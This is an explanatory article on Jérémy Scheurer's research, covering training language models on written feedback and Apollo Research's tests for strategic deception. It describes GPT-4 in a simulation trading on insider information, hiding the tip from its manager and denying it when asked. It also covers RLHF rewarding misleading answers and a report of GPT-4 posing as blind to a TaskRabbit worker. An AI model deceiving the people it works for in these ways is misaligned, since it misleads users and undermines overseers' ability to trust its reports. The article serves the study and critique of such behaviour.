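# Jérémy Scheurer's research on language feedback and strategic deception in language models

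## Scheurer's career and the ideas behind his work

Jérémy Scheurer is an AI safety researcher at Apollo Research, a company that tests advanced AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He works on language models, programs that can write and follow instructions because they have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. At New York University he studied how people can tell a model what they want, and trained models on written comments instead of the simple preference votes then in common use. At Apollo he has studied whether a model will mislead the people it works for.

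There is little public information about Scheurer's training. A short biography, *Jérémy Scheurer*, on the website of FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, lists a master's degree in computer science from ETH Zurich, a visiting position at New York University and a period at FAR.AI with the researcher Ethan Perez. The mentoring programme MATS uses the same text on its own page, *Jérémy Scheurer*, which gives his affiliation as Apollo. Both pages still describe him as "currently" at New York University, which is years out of date, so the affiliations on his papers are a better guide to where he was and when.

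### Telling a model what people want

Scheurer listed New York University as his only affiliation on *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022). His co-authors included Perez and Kyunghyun Cho, both also at the university. Scheurer and another co-author, Jun Shern Chan, thanked the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for funding the research. Open Philanthropy records a grant of $110,000 to Scheurer for independent research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) extended the work in March 2023, and on that paper he listed both New York University and FAR AI.

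Both papers start from a problem with pretraining, the first round of a language model's training. The model learns to continue text in the manner of what it was trained on, and much of that is false or offensive. Developers correct this by finetuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose or scores they set up. Deciding on those examples or scores is the hard part, because nobody can write down a complete rule for a good answer.

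The usual way round the problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, and RLHF makes use of this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey that Scheurer co-wrote, describes RLHF in three steps.

Suppose a chatbot's developers want it to give sound household advice, and a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt.

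1. The developers collect feedback. The chatbot writes two answers, and a person picks the better one. The developers gather many such choices, on many questions.
2. They train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. It reads the question and an answer and produces a number. Training adjusts it to reduce a loss, a measure of error that grows when the model gives the higher number to the answer that the person rejected.
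3. They finetune the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step searches for the version of the chatbot that maximises the average of *r(x) + λ(x)* over its own outputs *x*. Here *r(x)* is the reward model's score, and *λ(x)* is a correction term, often a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Because the reward model is only an estimate, a chatbot trained without this penalty will tend to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

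A reward model is also useful without any further training of the chatbot. In best-of-N sampling, developers have the chatbot write N answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the chatbot, so with N at 64, it has to write 64 answers to every new question. Scheurer and his colleagues used this method in both papers, sometimes with a different way of scoring.

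Scheurer and colleagues argued that RLHF wastes the rater's attention. A person who reads two answers about a wine stain and picks the second conveys only one bit of information, however much thought went into the choice. The same person could have written that the answer was fine except that it didn't warn against using the tumble dryer. In their alternative, Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), a model rewrites its output in response to such a comment, and the developers finetune on the best rewrite.

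Both of Scheurer's questions bear on a weakness in this approach. The reward model learns what people approve of, and people approve of some bad answers. A rater may prefer a confident answer about washing the shirt even if it would ruin the cotton, because the rater never tests the advice. In their survey, Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF will reward misleading behaviour whenever it can trick people into giving a good rating. They class this as a fundamental limitation, one that no improvement within RLHF can fully remove. Written comments don't remove it either, since the people who write them can also be fooled. The survey, from later in 2023, lists Scheurer's affiliation as Apollo Research.

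### The move to Apollo Research

Apollo Research announced its launch on 29 May 2023 as a London organisation for "evals", or evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do and tends to do (Apollo Research, 2023). It was concerned with AI that appears aligned but is not. The longer version of the announcement, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023), listed Scheurer among the starting members as a research scientist who would join "in a few months". Marius Hobbhahn became chief executive. Open Philanthropy provided $1,535,480 in start-up funding the following month (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*, 2023).

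The founders gave deception priority because much other safety work depends on detecting it. If a model conceals its aims, researchers cannot reliably measure whether a new training method has made it safer. The founders argued that a reliable detector would let researchers see when a method had failed and try again, whereas without one they might get only one attempt. They did not claim that detection alone would make AI safe.

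Apollo Research split its work between two groups. One studied interpretability, or what happens inside a network, and the other ran behavioural tests. According to a 2023 hiring notice from Apollo, Scheurer and Mikita Balesni led the behavioural testing, with guidance from Hobbhahn. The founders already expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually be able to fool every behavioural test, and they wrote that auditors would then need some access to a model's internals.

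A reader of the announcement, Lukas Finnveden, asked whether Apollo wanted to know if models *can* deceive or if they are *inclined* to. A researcher testing ability may coach the model as heavily as necessary, even finetuning it on examples of deceit, but one testing inclination has to see what the model does unprompted. Finnveden added that a test of inclination also needs some test of ability, since a model that never deceives may simply be bad at it. Hobbhahn replied that Apollo meant to do both. It would first test the components of deception with a lot of "handholding", then test deception more generally, and then repeat the tests with less and less help. After that, it would study which training methods make models more deceptive. Results from the early, heavily assisted tests would therefore be weak evidence of what a model does without help.

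Another worry was that a team trying to produce deceptive behaviour could build a harmful model by accident or show others how to build one. The founders called this plausible, but argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm. They also argued that a team can often test the ingredients of deception separately, such as whether a model has goals, reasons about means to an end, or understands its own situation. They compared this to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. The first argument will stop holding as models become more capable, and the founders said they would keep reviewing it.

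Apollo Research (2024) reported in a review of its first year that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. For the UK government's AI Safety Summit in late 2023, the team built a demonstration in which it found that the model GPT-4 would trade on inside information in a simulated setting and then lie about it. Apollo also did red-teaming for OpenAI, deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. It tested OpenAI's finetuning service, which lets customers train the company's models on their own examples, before the service was released.

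### Deception, error and scheming

A test for deception needs a definition that excludes ordinary mistakes. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) provides the one Apollo uses, defining strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Hobbhahn led the project, and Scheurer contributed to its core ideas.

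A lie that nobody believes still counts, because the definition requires only an attempt. The word "systematic" excludes a pathological liar who tells many people different and incoherent things. The clause about an outcome replaces the word "intentionally" in an earlier definition by Ward and colleagues. Apollo Research considered the two nearly identical in theory but thought that, in practice, an observer could determine more clearly whether a falsehood served an end than whether it was intentional. With this wording, experimenters can avoid a long argument about whether a language model can intend anything. The wording also makes deception a matter of degree, since deception is more strategic when it is more consistent and better planned.

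Apollo illustrates the difference between error and deception with two examples in which a user asks an AI assistant to book a flight to Canada.

- One assistant wants to do as the user asks but does not know how. It clicks on the first result with "Canada" in it and books a flight from London to the United States with Air Canada.
- The other understands the request perfectly well but wants the user to go to Germany. It finds flights to Canada, books one to Germany and tells the user that there were none to Canada.

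Both users hold the wrong ticket, and someone who sees only the ticket cannot tell the cases apart. The cases differ in what the assistant had found out and why it made the false statement. To distinguish them, an experimenter needs a record of what the assistant saw and, ideally, a second run in which it has no reason to prefer Germany. If the assistant doesn't make the false statement in the second run, that is evidence of strategy. If it still does, it is probably just confused.

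Much of what users call lying by chatbots is error. A hallucination is a fluent false statement that a model produces without any evident purpose, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever is asking, is harder to classify. Apollo treats it as a possible by-product of the training data unless there is evidence that it serves some goal. But Hobbhahn told Fortune (2025), "This is not just hallucinations. There's a very strategic kind of deception." He runs an organisation devoted to finding such deception, so his claim needs support from the experiments.

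Strategic deception is an act, whereas "deceptive alignment," as Apollo's 2023 text uses the term, is a condition of a whole system. A deceptively aligned model has goals its designers did not intend and uses strategic deception to achieve them. It behaves well when it perceives close oversight and otherwise pursues its own goals. A chatbot whose makers secretly instruct it to lie to customers is strategically deceptive but not deceptively aligned, because it does what its designers wanted.

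Apollo Research set a condition for calling a model deceptively aligned, which is important for interpreting its later experiments. The deceptive behaviour must persist under some pressure to be honest. If a model deceives in one set-up but stops once the experimenter edits the instructions to ask for honesty, it has shown only an *instance* of deceptively aligned behaviour. The exception is a model that becomes honest because the new instructions hint that someone is watching. That change doesn't count against the label, because a deceptively aligned model would do the same. The exception is hard to apply in practice, as a request for honesty can easily also hint that someone is checking.

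Apollo has since switched to the word "scheming" for an AI's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The idea is close to deceptive alignment, with an emphasis on concealment. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) acknowledges that people still use the word for a range of different things. It focuses on the narrower question of whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms their developers use to align and control them or their successors.

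### From sponsored project to company

Apollo began without its own legal identity. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, lending the project its charitable status. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected to leave that arrangement within 6 to 12 months but had not decided what would follow. One option was a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a stated public purpose. They were wary of this option, writing that selling audits might fit the mission but that trying to maximise profit from them would create "obvious perverse incentives", and that ideally philanthropic or public money would pay for everything. In an early funding request, Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, however, the stated plan was to convert to a PBC within a year.

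After more than two and a half years, Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January 2026 that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It also thought safety research and tools were so far behind the risks that the response had to be much larger, and it expected AI safety to become a big market, which it wanted to help shape. Apollo Research had already complained in its 2024 review that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time, and that it had lost good candidates to industry because it could not make firm offers quickly or match industry salaries.

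The new company raised a seed round led by the investor 50Y and set up a separate product team, whose first focus is software for monitoring AI coding agents. Philanthropy still funds part of the governance and research work. Apollo bought the intellectual property it needed from the non-profit at a price based on an outside valuation.

The old worry about incentives remains, because Apollo evaluates models for the companies that build them and also hopes to sell to firms that build or use AI agents. Its main published safeguard is a "mission seat" on the board, held by a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was already one of Apollo's official advisers in 2024. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the other two directors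 could overrule him in an ordinary majority vote. Apollo will add a second mission seat if the board grows to six.

*Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a shift in Apollo Research's work from evaluations of scheming to a "Science of Scheming", which studies whether and how such behaviour will arise in future systems as training methods change. Scheurer has stayed at the company through these changes. A job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, listed him in an evaluations team of eleven under Hobbhahn, and in late 2026 the company's team page, *About Apollo*, listed him as a Member of Technical Staff in its Science group.

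## Experiments in training models on written feedback

At New York University, Scheurer and his colleagues tried Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) on summarising Reddit posts and writing short computer programs. ILF replaces the rater's vote with a written comment. The programming task is easier to illustrate because a computer can check whether the programs work.

### How ILF works

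In one example from *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), the model has to write a Python function that adds up the three smallest positive numbers in a list.

1. The model writes a program, which sorts the list and adds up the first three entries. This gives the right answer for the sample list in the task, where every number is positive. For the list −5, 0, 2, 3, 10 it gives −3 instead of 15.
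2. A person comments that the code adds the three smallest numbers of any kind and needs to ignore zero and negatives.
3. A refinement model reads the task, the faulty program and the comment, and writes a new version, called a refinement. Here it adds one line that drops every number not above zero.
4. The developers select a good refinement. For code, they run tests and keep a program that passes. For summaries, they generate several refinements and have a model pick the best.
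5. They finetune the original model on the task paired with the chosen refinement.

The last step trains the model to produce a good answer from the task alone, without the faulty program or the comment, so nobody has to supply a comment once training is over. The developers can then collect comments on the new model's outputs and repeat the cycle.

In their 2023 paper on summaries, Scheurer and colleagues derived this recipe from the goal of training a model to produce each summary *x* with probability proportional to exp(*βR(x)*), where *R(x)* is a score for the summary's quality. Better summaries are therefore more likely, and *β* sets how strongly quality counts.

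Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, because that would require scoring every possible text. Scheurer and colleagues instead used importance sampling, a standard technique that draws from an easier distribution and weights each draw to correct for the difference. They drew refinements by drafting, commenting and rewriting. The weight of a refinement should be its target probability divided by the probability that this procedure would produce it. The second probability can't feasibly be computed, since it depends on every draft and comment that could have led to the same text. They assumed that it was the same for all refinements, so the weights depend only on exp(*βR*).

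Suppose two refinements score 0.9 and 0.8. With *β* at 10, the first counts about 2.7 times as much as the second, and with *β* at 100, about 22,000 times as much. As *β* grows without limit, the best refinement receives all the weight. Training then maximizes the likelihood of that one text, which is ordinary finetuning.

The equal-probability assumption is convenient but unrealistic, because models produce some rewrites far more readily than others. The paper's only justification is that good human comments make all the samples equally good. The paper also presents ILF as a way to get a varied range of good outputs, but letting *β* grow without limit leaves only the best outputs in the target distribution. An appendix derives the same algorithm by treating comments as evidence that updates the model. This gives ILF a Bayesian interpretation like the one that co-authors Tomasz Korbak and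 Ethan Perez had already worked out for RLHF with another colleague. Neither derivation guarantees that the approximation is close.

### Summaries

Scheurer and colleagues began their 2022 paper by testing whether a model could act on a comment. They asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to remove up to three specified words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive words, and to leave everything else unchanged. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time. The next largest, with about 6.7 billion, did so 8.7% of the time, and the smallest about 1%. The researchers used only the largest models from then on.

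They then wrote comments on 100 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. A model produced 20 refinements of each summary, and they kept the one that another OpenAI model rated closest in meaning to the comment. After finetuning on these refinements, GPT-3 had a win rate of 51.0% against the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. (A win rate is how often judges prefer one method's output to another's, counting ties as half.) Finetuning on the unrefined summaries gave 44.0%.

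It would be remarkable if a model learned to write human-level summaries from 100 comments, but the evidence is weak. The test covered 100 posts, with a standard error of five percentage points, and the researchers judged the summaries themselves.

The 2023 study was much larger. Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 annotators to work through 5,000 training posts. For each post, an annotator chose between two summaries, commented on the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The data and the human evaluations cost $40,000. The new human summaries were a harder standard to match, since judges preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time.

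Against these, GPT-3 finetuned on 5,000 refinements had a win rate of 31.3%. Finetuning on the 5,000 human summaries gave 28.9%, and on the unrefined drafts 27.3%, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. The authors were surprised that machine rewrites taught the model better than human summaries of higher quality. Their explanation is that the rewrites were closer to what GPT-3 would write anyway and therefore easier to imitate. The lead is small, though, and it almost vanished in a second evaluation with a different set of competing summaries:

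| Method, trained on 5,000 examples | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| ILF, then best-of-64 with a reward model | 50.8% |
| Best-of-64 with a reward model, no ILF | 45.1% |
| ILF alone | 36.0% |
| Finetuning on human summaries | 35.4% |
| Finetuning on comments and refinements together | 26.1% |

The best result came from combining ILF with a reward model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of summaries. The reward model alone did better than ILF alone, though it needed 64 summaries for every post. On a sample of the posts, annotators took about 62 seconds to choose between two summaries, 183 seconds to write a comment, and 196 seconds to write an entire summary.

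The 2022 result did not replicate. With 100 comments, ILF now reached only 19.6%, the same as finetuning on the drafts and below the 22.5% of the instruction-following model that wrote them. Part of the drop reflects the better human summaries, but that doesn't explain why ILF lost its lead over the other methods. The authors suspect that the difference lies in the comments. In 2022 they wrote the comments themselves and often described what the summary should contain, so a refinement that resembled the comment was usually good. The annotators' comments were far more varied, and choosing refinements by similarity to them did no better than choosing at random, with a win rate of 48.3% against a random pick.

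Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed the selection method. They asked the model, in five wordings, whether each refinement incorporated the comment, and chose the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes". This beat a random pick 56.0% of the time. Choosing the longest refinement did so 65.0% of the time, which suggests that the model was not very good at judging refinements. The disappointing 100-comment result already used the new method, so the failure of the old one can't be the full explanation. The prompts, training settings and judges had also changed, and no experiment separated these causes.

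The comments themselves helped. When the model rewrote its drafts without any comment, judges preferred the rewrite 59.4% of the time. With a comment, the figure rose to 63.9%, and selecting from five refinements raised it to 69.1%. So about half of the total improvement came from asking for another attempt.

Two or three rounds of finetuning with 100 comments each did no better than a single round with the same total. Retraining GPT-3 from scratch on the refinements from all three rounds achieved a win rate of 55.6% over the single round, but the same approach with two rounds did not help. Scheurer and his coauthors guessed that repeated finetuning makes a model lose what it learned earlier.

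### Programs

Angelica Chen led the code study, which used CodeGen, a programming model with 6.1 billion parameters, and 974 beginner-level tasks from a benchmark called Mostly Basic Python Problems. CodeGen failed all 30 attempts at 321 of the tasks. For each of these, the team had annotators comment on one failed program and repair it, which took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average.

By the finding from the word-removal test, a model this small should have been unable to use comments. With one worked example in the prompt, it did repair only 2% of programs on the first try. But after finetuning on 44 human repairs it repaired 19%, so the size limit applied to models that had no training in using comments. Given 30 attempts, this refinement model produced at least one working program for 61% of 128 further tasks. That yielded the 78 programs on which the team finetuned the original CodeGen.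 They tested it on 100 other tasks:

| What CodeGen trained on | Solved on first try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF refinements | 36% | 68% |
| Repairs by InstructGPT, using its own comments | 19–25% | 55–59% |

The ten-point gain over the untrained model is substantial for 78 examples. The three-point lead over human repairs is small for a test of 100 tasks, and it disappears when the models get ten tries at each task. As with the summaries, Chen and colleagues think that refinements work well as training data because they stay close to the model's own style and fix the mistakes it makes.

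Scheurer and his colleagues also tried replacing the human comments with ones written by InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, but these worked badly. InstructGPT sometimes wrote "Great job!" about a CodeGen program that didn't work, and its comments addressed 1.1 bugs each, compared with 1.8 for human comments. Using more of its comments, on up to 200 tasks, did not close the gap with human feedback. The comments may not be the only cause, because InstructGPT also wrote the repairs in this test. The researchers expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

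### The safety case and its limits

In an online post about the two 2023 papers, the authors argued that written comments could make training safer because they can explain what the rater liked, whereas a vote leaves the model to guess. For example, if an agent runs to the right, reaches its goal and gets a favorable vote, it may learn to run to the right rather than to reach the goal.

They also described ILF as guidance on process. RLHF encourages whatever raises the score, which might include flattering the user or, in an extreme case, hacking the computers that record the score. In ILF, the refinements show the model what to change at each step of training. Since ILF only trains the model to imitate examples, it avoids reinforcement learning, which some safety researchers consider more dangerous than supervised finetuning.

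None of the experiments tested these claims. The argument about process seems the weakest, because the annotators commented on finished summaries and programs, not on how the model produced them. ILF also still relies on scores, since a model's rating determines which of five refined summaries to imitate. But choosing among five refinements leaves much less room to exploit a faulty score than a long run of reinforcement learning would.

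Scheurer and his coauthors wrote that ILF could not yet replace RLHF. A trained reward model can score any number of new outputs, whereas ILF needs a new comment for every output it refines. They left open whether supervised finetuning is safer. It also carries a risk, because as AI-written text spreads, a model trained to predict text might predict what a malicious AI would write. Since ILF, like RLHF, relies on human judgement, they hoped that AI assistants could help people comment on work too difficult for them to assess alone.

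The authors' statements about efficiency are not quite consistent. The code paper concludes that using human comments is more "sample-efficient" than training on demonstrations alone, meaning that it achieves more with the same number of examples. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) repeat this in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, a journal article that combines the two studies. But in the post, the authors say their papers did not demonstrate higher sample efficiency.

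The difference may come from what each was comparing, since the post was discussing reinforcement learning and the code paper only demonstrations. The code paper's claim still needs qualifying. ILF beat training on an equal number of the benchmark's solutions, but it barely beat training on an equal number of human repairs, and it had used 44 other human repairs to train the refinement model. Only the summary study compared feedback directly with votes, and there using votes worked better and took a third of the annotators' time.

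### Training on critiques since then

Training on written feedback has continued beyond the models of 2023, mostly with AI systems writing the feedback. Scheurer and colleagues already regarded Anthropic's Constitutional AI as ILF with model-written feedback. In that method, a model criticises its own answers and developers finetune it on the improved versions.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor. A large model criticises a small model's answers, the small model tries again, and training aims to improve its first attempts. On a set of logic puzzles, reinforcement learning with scores alone raised accuracy from 5.8% to 37.3%, while the two methods that used critiques reached 80.2% and 88.0%. Critiques helped much less on competition mathematics, where accuracy was 52.6% with scores alone and 54.8%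 and 56.7% with the two critique methods. Song, Chen and colleagues also replaced the critique with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, and their method did worse. This is good evidence that the content of a critique matters, at least for problems with checkable answers.

In this framework, ILF's learning method is the special case where the model imitates successful rewrites and learns nothing from failed ones. Song and colleagues instead compare each rewrite with the average first attempt, so the model also learns to avoid failed rewrites. This worked better than imitating successes alone. Their other method trains the model to predict the critique. Scheurer and colleagues had tried something similar when they finetuned GPT-3 on comments and refinements together, but the resulting model came last in their evaluation. They suspected that their models, data or settings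 were the cause.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) drop the rewriting step in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. They train a model to produce an answer when given the task and the comment that the answer received. A user can then ask for an answer that would earn praise. The model also learns from bad answers, because it learns which comments go with them. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat strong methods based on scores.

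According to *MulFeRL* (2026), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) has a copy of the model read the comment and reassess the original answer word by word. Training then moves the model towards the copy's judgements. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the copy as well, and justifies this with the same kind of Bayesian argument as ILF's appendix. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that, for a common family of such methods, moving a model towards a copy that scores higher does not necessarily raise the model's own score.

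Comments can also be used to train the reward model, which would remove the need for a new comment on every output. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, did this for tasks without a checkable answer. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write stories. Training with a reward model that had learned from an expert's written assessments matched the results of training directly on the expert's scores, with a tenth as many assessments for Haiku and a third as many for Qwen. When the reward model for the stories learned from the scores alone, Qwen soon began writing stories that the reward model rated highly but the expert did not like.

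Scheurer and his co-authors hoped for this sort of efficiency from ILF, but the "expert" here was a stronger Claude model. Song and colleagues also used a model as the critic. Experiments with model critics cannot establish how useful human comments are, which was Scheurer's original question. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) returns to that question, and its title states its conclusion. It compares revisions that a model makes with a user's comment to revisions it makes from the conversation alone.

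*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), places the 2023 summary paper among the early studies that trained models on the refinements and discarded the critiques. They write that keeping the critiques preserves more information but may teach the model to follow incorrect ones. They consider it still unclear when written feedback lets a model learn from fewer examples.

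## Tests of whether models deceive their users

OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-4 to be helpful, harmless and honest. At Apollo, Scheurer tested whether the model would still behave this way when honesty put it at a disadvantage. In 2023 he and two colleagues had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio, put it under pressure to make money and gave it an illegal way to do so. Mikita Balesni created the trading task, and Marius Hobbhahn supervised the project.

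### The insider-trading study

*GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes a test in which GPT-4 played the automated trader of an invented investment firm. A long prompt listed the actions the model could take, such as looking up market data, messaging colleagues and buying or selling shares. One simulated email warned that the firm was struggling and needed to make money. Another reported a merger that the companies had not yet announced. Trading on such a tip is illegal, and according to Hogg (2023), in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*, the model was also warned that management would be unhappy to discover it. If GPT-4 made a trade, it had to tell its manager what information it had based the decision on.

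The researchers ran the scenario 300 times without telling GPT-4 to lie. It bought the shares in about 75% of runs, and in about 78% of those trades, its report to the manager left out the tip. The researchers then had the manager ask GPT-4 whether it had known about the merger beforehand, and it denied this in about 88% of the runs with a misleading report.

Each of these percentages is a share of the group before it. Multiplying the first two shows that GPT-4 both traded and concealed the reason in about 58% of all runs. In roughly half of all runs, it also denied the truth when asked.

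The researchers also changed the prompt to see what the behaviour depended on. The last column here multiplies the other two:

| Version of the prompt | Traded on the tip | Hid the tip, among trades | Traded and hid it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Illegal trades discouraged | 8% | 95% | under 8% |
| No email about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% | 6% |
| No pressure | 0% | – | 0% |

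The warning against illegal trades prevented most of GPT-4's deception, because it prevented most of the trades. The 95% covers only the few trades that remained. GPT-4 had made those against its instructions, so it had more to hide, and the figure doesn't show that the warning made it more deceptive. If the researchers ran this version 300 times too, the 95% comes from only about 24 trades.

The version without pressure left out the email about poor results and the examples of failed trades. GPT-4 made no illegal trades in this version, which is the best evidence that pressure mattered. But the result shows nothing about honesty, because GPT-4 had no illegal trades to report.

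The false report is unlikely to have been an ordinary mistake, because the tip was in the prompt and in some runs GPT-4 wrote out a plan to keep it from the manager before sending the report. The false report served a purpose, so it fits Apollo's definition of strategic deception. One weakness of the test is that the prompt included sample reasoning before the simulated actions, and some of this reasoning weighed the profit from an illegal trade against the risk of getting caught. GPT-4 was therefore continuing a text in which someone had already considered making an illegal trade.

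### Reception

The results were presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023 to an audience from governments, civil society and AI companies. In *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit*, Apollo Research stressed that the test ran in a simulation and that no real trades took place. It also wrote that the behaviour "occurs consistently", which is true only of the version with full pressure.

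Hogg, reporting for Fortune, described the video that Apollo showed there. In it, GPT-4 at first refuses to trade because the risk is too high. The user then reminds it that the merger announcement is only hours away, and warns that a downturn could put the firm out of business and that everyone is counting on it. GPT-4 makes the trade, gives its manager other reasons, and denies having known about the merger. The article's headline mentioned the illegal trade and the lie but left out GPT-4's initial refusal.

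Apollo Research lists the BBC and Bloomberg among the outlets that covered the study. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, referred to it in a speech on AI and law. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited it in his statement for the AI Insight Forum, which US Senator Chuck Schumer organised to inform fellow senators. A workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation.

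The study has received a lot of attention for one that tested a single model in a single scenario. The Washington think tank CSIS warns in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that results of this kind are "easy to misread" because researchers deliberately stage the conflicts and temptations in the tests.

### What critics have objected to

The Batch noted that a single scenario cannot show how often models lie in other situations. Scheurer and his co-authors had already accepted this, calling their result "an existence proof" and declining to say how likely the behaviour is in practice (quoted in Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*). The result does show that OpenAI's training did not reliably stop GPT-4 from deceiving the people it worked for. The 58% figure applies only to the experiment, and removing one email cut it to 6%.

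Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also object to how researchers look for scheming. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers lived with their animals, hoped for success and wrote down the most impressive signs. The excitement ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

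The fear is that AI researchers do something similar when they keep adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves. A well-known story about GPT-4 supports this fear. The model reportedly pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and the prompts are not public.

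The insider-trading study also came out of red-teaming, a deliberate search for bad behaviour, so the researchers chose the scenario knowing roughly what it would produce. But they went well beyond an anecdote by counting outcomes over hundreds of runs and removing the pressure to see what changed. In their summary of the study, Summerfield and colleagues quote a line of the model's reasoning but leave out the rates and these comparisons. They acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper they discuss.

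Their point about role-play is harder to answer. The researchers asked GPT-4 to play a trader under pressure, and it may have just continued the story as a human author would. The Batch similarly suggests that a program trained to predict human writing will predict the words of people who give in to pressure. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance reveals little about the actor's own wishes or conduct off stage. They propose testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but informed that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, the sinister plot makes no difference to its behavior.

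If the study is meant to show that GPT-4 had a hidden goal of its own, this objection succeeds, because the prompt supplied the goal. But Apollo's definition of strategic deception doesn't require such a goal, and the manager is misled even if the model is only playing a trader. Companies also routinely give AI agents a role and a target. For such uses, the study supports the warning in Apollo's summary that a model trying to be helpful may adopt strategies its makers do not endorse.

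### The scenario on newer models

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, begins with a hypothetical program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, although nothing in it aims to mislead anyone. Weighting the coins would change the rate without making the program deceitful. A false report therefore proves little by itself. To show that a model is deceiving someone, an experimenter needs evidence that the false statement depends on its effect on that person.

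Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, rebuilt the trading scenario with two newer models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model scores every possible next word, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Shkolnikov used these scores to measure which answer a model favoured before the random pick. In a separate test with equipment logs, chance produced false answers. When the software could still pick the false answer, about one answer in five was false, including cases where the model favoured the true one. But chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 result, because a model that denies something in 88% of runs probably favours denying it, if only to stay consistent with the misleading report it has just written.

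The most useful experiment varied what the manager knew. In one version, she knew only what the model reported about the trade. In the other, she had already seen the message containing the tip, so a denial could not fool her. The preference for concealment was higher when the manager had not seen the message, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This suggests that the models' answers depended partly on whether she could be misled. The 2023 study had no such comparison.

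The effect varied with the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. A follow-up on how the prompt described the manager's beliefs was inconclusive.

Shkolnikov also tested where the deceptive strategy came from. In some runs, he gave the model only a motive, telling it to preserve its gains and that admitting to the tip would forfeit them. In others, he also gave it a tactic, telling it to attribute the trade to public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points more than the motive alone for Gemma, and by 24 for Qwen. GPT-4 had hidden the tip in most of its trades without any such instruction, but it was a different model given a different prompt, so its results don't show how Gemma and Qwen would behave with that prompt.

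Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has shown that a deceptive aim came from the model itself, since the prompt or the training data can always explain it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who describes the 2023 result as a machine deciding to commit a crime. But it would be too strict a standard for safety testing, because everything a model does comes from its training and its input. Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behaviour can do harm whatever its source.

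### From finding scheming to explaining it

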